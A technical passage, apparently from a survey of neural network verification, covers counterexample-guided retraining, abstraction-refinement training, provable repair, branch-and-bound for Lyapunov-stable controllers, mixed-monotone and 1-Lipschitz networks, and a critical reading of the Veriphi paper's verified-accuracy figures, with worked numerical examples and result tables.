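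Counterexample-guided retraining does change the weights. The steps are to verify the network, add any real counterexamples to the training data with the correct label, retrain, and verify again. This resembles adversarial training, but a complete verifier can also find inputs that attacks miss, like the altered "eight" described earlier. However, each counterexample corrects the network at only one point. Retraining may create new counterexamples elsewhere, and the loop is not guaranteed to end. It produces a proof only if a final verification finds no counterexamples.

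### Training on the regions where the bound fails

Abstraction-refinement-guided training (ART), by Lin and colleagues, changes both the bound and the weights. It divides a property's input region into smaller regions, computes a bound on each, and trains the network to remove the violations. It also splits the regions where the bound fails to prove the property, which tightens the relaxation there.

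The earlier example with the adjustable weight w shows why the combination helps. Cutting the box of radius 1 into equal slices along x₂ limits how much the x₂ values used to bound the two neurons can differ. For w up to 1, a slice of width d has an IBP bound of 0.5 − d·w.

| Slices | IBP bound on each | Bound at w = 1 | Weights that IBP certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 − 2w | −1.5 | w < 0.25 |
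| 2 | 0.5 − w | −0.5 | w < 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 − 0.5w | 0 | w < 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 − 0.25w | 0.25 | all w up to 1 |

Splitting the box into eight slices proves the property without any training. With four slices, one gradient step at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers w from 1 to 0.975 and makes every bound positive. IBP training on the undivided box took six such steps and reduced w to 0.19. Splitting therefore preserves almost all of the network's sensitivity to x₂, and the network can still assign (0, 3) to the rival class.

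Splitting also helps to distinguish loose bounds from real counterexamples. As the regions shrink, a loose bound rises towards the true margin. But in regions around the counterexample (1, 2), the bound approaches −0.5 and stays negative until the weights change.

If the regions cover the whole input set and all their sound bounds are positive for the final weights, the trained network is proved to satisfy the property. This approach suits networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu. Halving every coordinate once turns one region into 32 for a network with five inputs, but into 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image, so in high dimensions a method that splits inputs must be very selective about which splits it makes.

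### Repairing a finished network

Retraining changes all the weights, which may be undesirable in a network that mostly works. Provable repair instead looks for a small change that guarantees specified corrections. If only the output layer may change, the margin at any fixed input is a linear function of that layer's weights, so a linear program can find the smallest change that corrects a list of inputs, or prove that no change to that layer corrects them all.

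In the worked example, no repair of the output layer can correct (1, 2) while leaving (0, 3) in the rival class. Both inputs produce the hidden outputs 3 and 0, so every output layer gives them the same margin.

Changing the first layer works. Reducing the weight on x₁ in the first neuron from 1 to 0.4 gives

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(0.4x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The margin rises to 0.1 at (1, 2) and remains −0.5 at (0, 3). The minimum margin over the box around (0, 1) is now 0.1, so the whole box is safe. The minimum margin over the box around the origin is still 0.5.

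But the repair invalidates another certificate. Before the change, IBP proved that the network assigned every input within 0.375 of (2, 0) to the rival class. The point (1.625, 0) is on the edge of that box, and the repaired network assigns it to the other class with a margin of 0.225. Checking the repaired input, the nearby box and the original box would not have revealed this.

A repair is therefore guaranteed to preserve only the properties included in the repair problem. A verifier has to prove any others again. Previously certified properties are easy to include if the repair changes only the output layer, because the hidden neurons' intervals over each certified box stay the same and the requirement that the IBP bound remain positive can be written as linear constraints. If the repair changes an earlier layer, those intervals may change, and the old certificates need rechecking.

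### Branch-and-bound in training

A controller steers a physical system towards a target state. To prove that it succeeds, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If x is the current state and x′ the next one, a standard condition is

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. The condition must hold throughout a region of states with V below some limit. V then shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step, so the system cannot leave the region and must approach the target.

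Controllers often have few state variables, but a proof can still take many hours, as it did for the quadrotor controller described earlier. Shi and colleagues use branch-and-bound during certified training to produce controllers that are easier to prove stable. They train on boxes of states and split the boxes on which the bound fails.

For example, the one-variable system x′ = 1.5x + u moves away from zero without the control u. With the controller u = −kx, V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1, the condition is 0.9|x| − |x′| ≥ 0. For k = 1, the next state is always 0.5x, so the controller is stable. IBP fails to verify this because it bounds 1.5x and −kx separately. The table gives IBP's lower bound on 0.9|x| − |x′|.

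| States | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.55 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.175 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 to 1 | −0.075 | 0.30 |

The bound on the undivided interval is negative for both controllers. Training on its gradient moves k from 1 towards 1.5, which reduces the number of intervals the proof needs from four to two. Splitting keeps the bound tight enough for training to succeed.

With several state variables, the program must also choose which coordinate to split. It can compute the bounds that each split would produce and keep the split that raises them most. Boxes with positive bounds need no further division unless later changes to the weights make their bounds negative.

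States next to the target need separate treatment because V is almost zero there, so even a small error in the bound breaks the condition. In the example, an interval that contains zero passes the test only if the bound is exact, and the width of other intervals must shrink in proportion to their distance from zero.

This route can produce a proof for the chosen region if the final bounds cover all of it. The proof applies to the mathematical model of the system, and a real quadrotor may behave differently. The number of boxes may also grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

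### Mixed-monotone networks

Some architectures make the bound itself simple. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference of two subnetworks, f = P − Q, whose outputs never decrease when an input increases. They ensure this by using the absolute values of the weights. If every input coordinate lies between its values at the corners x_low and x_high, then

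P(x_low) − Q(x_high) ≤ f(x) ≤ P(x_high) − Q(x_low).

Running the two subnetworks at two corners of the box is therefore enough to compute the bounds. IBP gives the same bounds on such a network, but took 10 to 11 times as long in the experiments.

The bounds depend on how the network splits a function between P and Q. On the interval [0, 2], the function 1 − |x − 1| ranges from 0 to 1. Setting P = x and Q = 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −2 and 2. Setting P = min(x, 1) and Q = max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −1 and 1 for the same function.

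No such pair can give tighter bounds. As the inputs increase, every rise in the output must come from P and every fall from Q, and neither can reverse its earlier changes. The distance between the bounds is therefore at least the sum of all rises and falls along any path on which no input decreases. Here the function rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the distance is at least 2.

The same argument shows that this design cannot prove the worked example on the whole box. The margins at (−1, −1), (0, −1), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. They change by a total of 4 along this path, so the upper and lower bounds must be at least 4 apart. The two bounds always add up to the sum of the margins at the first and last corners, which is 3 here, so the lower bound can be at most −0.5. A mixed-monotone network could still classify these inputs well by computing a different function.

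Fingerhut and colleagues use an architecture whose bounds are fast to compute, and they tighten those bounds by training with the squared prediction error plus β times the distance between the bounds. They measure tightness as this distance divided by the width of the true output range, estimated from samples, so a value of 1 means the bounds are exact. On a function of one input, raising β from 0 to 0.05 reduced this value from 1.82 to 1.004 and slightly improved accuracy. At β = 1, the R² score, which is 1 for perfect predictions, fell from about 0.98 to 0.94.

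They also compared bounding methods on eight-layer networks for this function:

| Method | Tightness | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 1.053 | 0.21 ms |
| IBP | 1.053 | 2.35 ms |
| CROWN | 1.264 | 53.8 ms |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 4,330 ms |

CROWN is looser than IBP here, as Zhang and colleagues found on an IBP-trained network. Tightness also depends on network depth. At a radius of 0.05, the two-corner bounds had a tightness of 5.92 on two-layer networks and 1.19 on eight-layer networks. Zonotopes, the sets that DeepZ propagates, had a tightness of 1.08 and 1.38, respectively.

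All these experiments involve regression or simulated systems, so how useful the design is for image classification is unknown. If the two-corner bound satisfies the property on a box, the property is proved for that box, and training on the bound makes such a proof more likely for new boxes.

### 1-Lipschitz networks

A network is 1-Lipschitz for input boxes if changing every input coordinate by at most ε changes each class score by at most ε. The margin can then fall by at most 2ε, so a margin above 2ε at the centre of the box proves that the label is the same throughout the box. At ε = 8/255, a margin of 0.063 is enough. Checking the margin takes one ordinary pass through the network, without branch-and-bound.

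SortNet achieves this with layers that sort their inputs and combine them using weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Neither operation can increase the largest change in any coordinate. The next table gives De Palma's comparison of SortNet's published results with single CC-Dist networks. Ordinary accuracy is before the slash and certified accuracy is after it.

| Dataset and ε | SortNet | CC-Dist |
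|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 81.55 / 64.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 55.13 / 35.52 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | 14.79 / 9.54 | 28.17 / 13.96 |

A better verifier could not close CC-Dist's gap to SortNet at 8/255, because the CC-Dist network withstood AutoAttack on only 36.80% of the test images, fewer than SortNet can certify. On Tiny ImageNet, CC-Dist leads and a better verifier could not close the gap either, because CC-Dist certifies more images than SortNet classifies correctly.

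The Lipschitz limit applies everywhere, including where the network does not need to be robust. This may explain why SortNet does poorly at small radii, where a less restricted network's output can change more with its input. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, and suggests that SortNet-type networks could also learn from an adversarially trained teacher, but nobody has yet reported trying this.

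### Does the dataset determine the best training method?

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) argue in *Veriphi* that certified training suits simple datasets and adversarial training suits complex ones. They trained small recursive networks of about 191,000 parameters and used β-CROWN to try to verify 512 random test images at each radius. The table gives some of their verified accuracy results.

| Dataset | ε | IBP training | PGD training |
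|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 18% | 30% |
| MNIST | 0.04 | 47% | 43% |
| MNIST | 0.08 | 78% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 78% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 1% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0% | 58% |

The MNIST figures cannot all be right, because the verified share rises from 18% to 78% as the radius grows. A box of radius 0.08 contains the box of radius 0.01 around the same image, so the share of robust images cannot rise with the radius. A verifier's bounds also normally get looser. Random samples of 512 images would explain differences of only a few percentage points.

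The 94% on CIFAR-10 is also hard to believe. Certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, and Gowal and colleagues' normally trained network reached only 83.34%. The evaluation may have counted images whose predicted label stayed the same, even if that label was wrong. A network that always gave the same answer would then score 100%. Ordinary accuracy would help settle this, but Deshmukh and colleagues do not report it.

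The two networks were also trained at different perturbation radii. On CIFAR-10, the PGD network was trained at ε = 8/255 and the IBP network at 2/255. On MNIST, the radii were 2/255 and 1/255, both far below the 0.08 (about 20/255) at which the comparison favours IBP. The verifier also bounds each class score separately before comparing them, which loosens the bound for both networks.

Larger experiments contradict the conclusion about CIFAR-10. De Palma lists 56.18% certified accuracy for IBP training at ε = 2/255 (about 0.008), while an adversarially trained network reached 1.2% on the first 500 images. These networks are convolutional, so the recursive ones could behave differently, but IBP training does not always fail on CIFAR-10.

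Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of input dimension from that of image complexity. They suggest testing on Fashion-MNIST, whose images are the same size as MNIST's but more complex. A useful test would also train with both methods at the same radius and verify the same images throughout.
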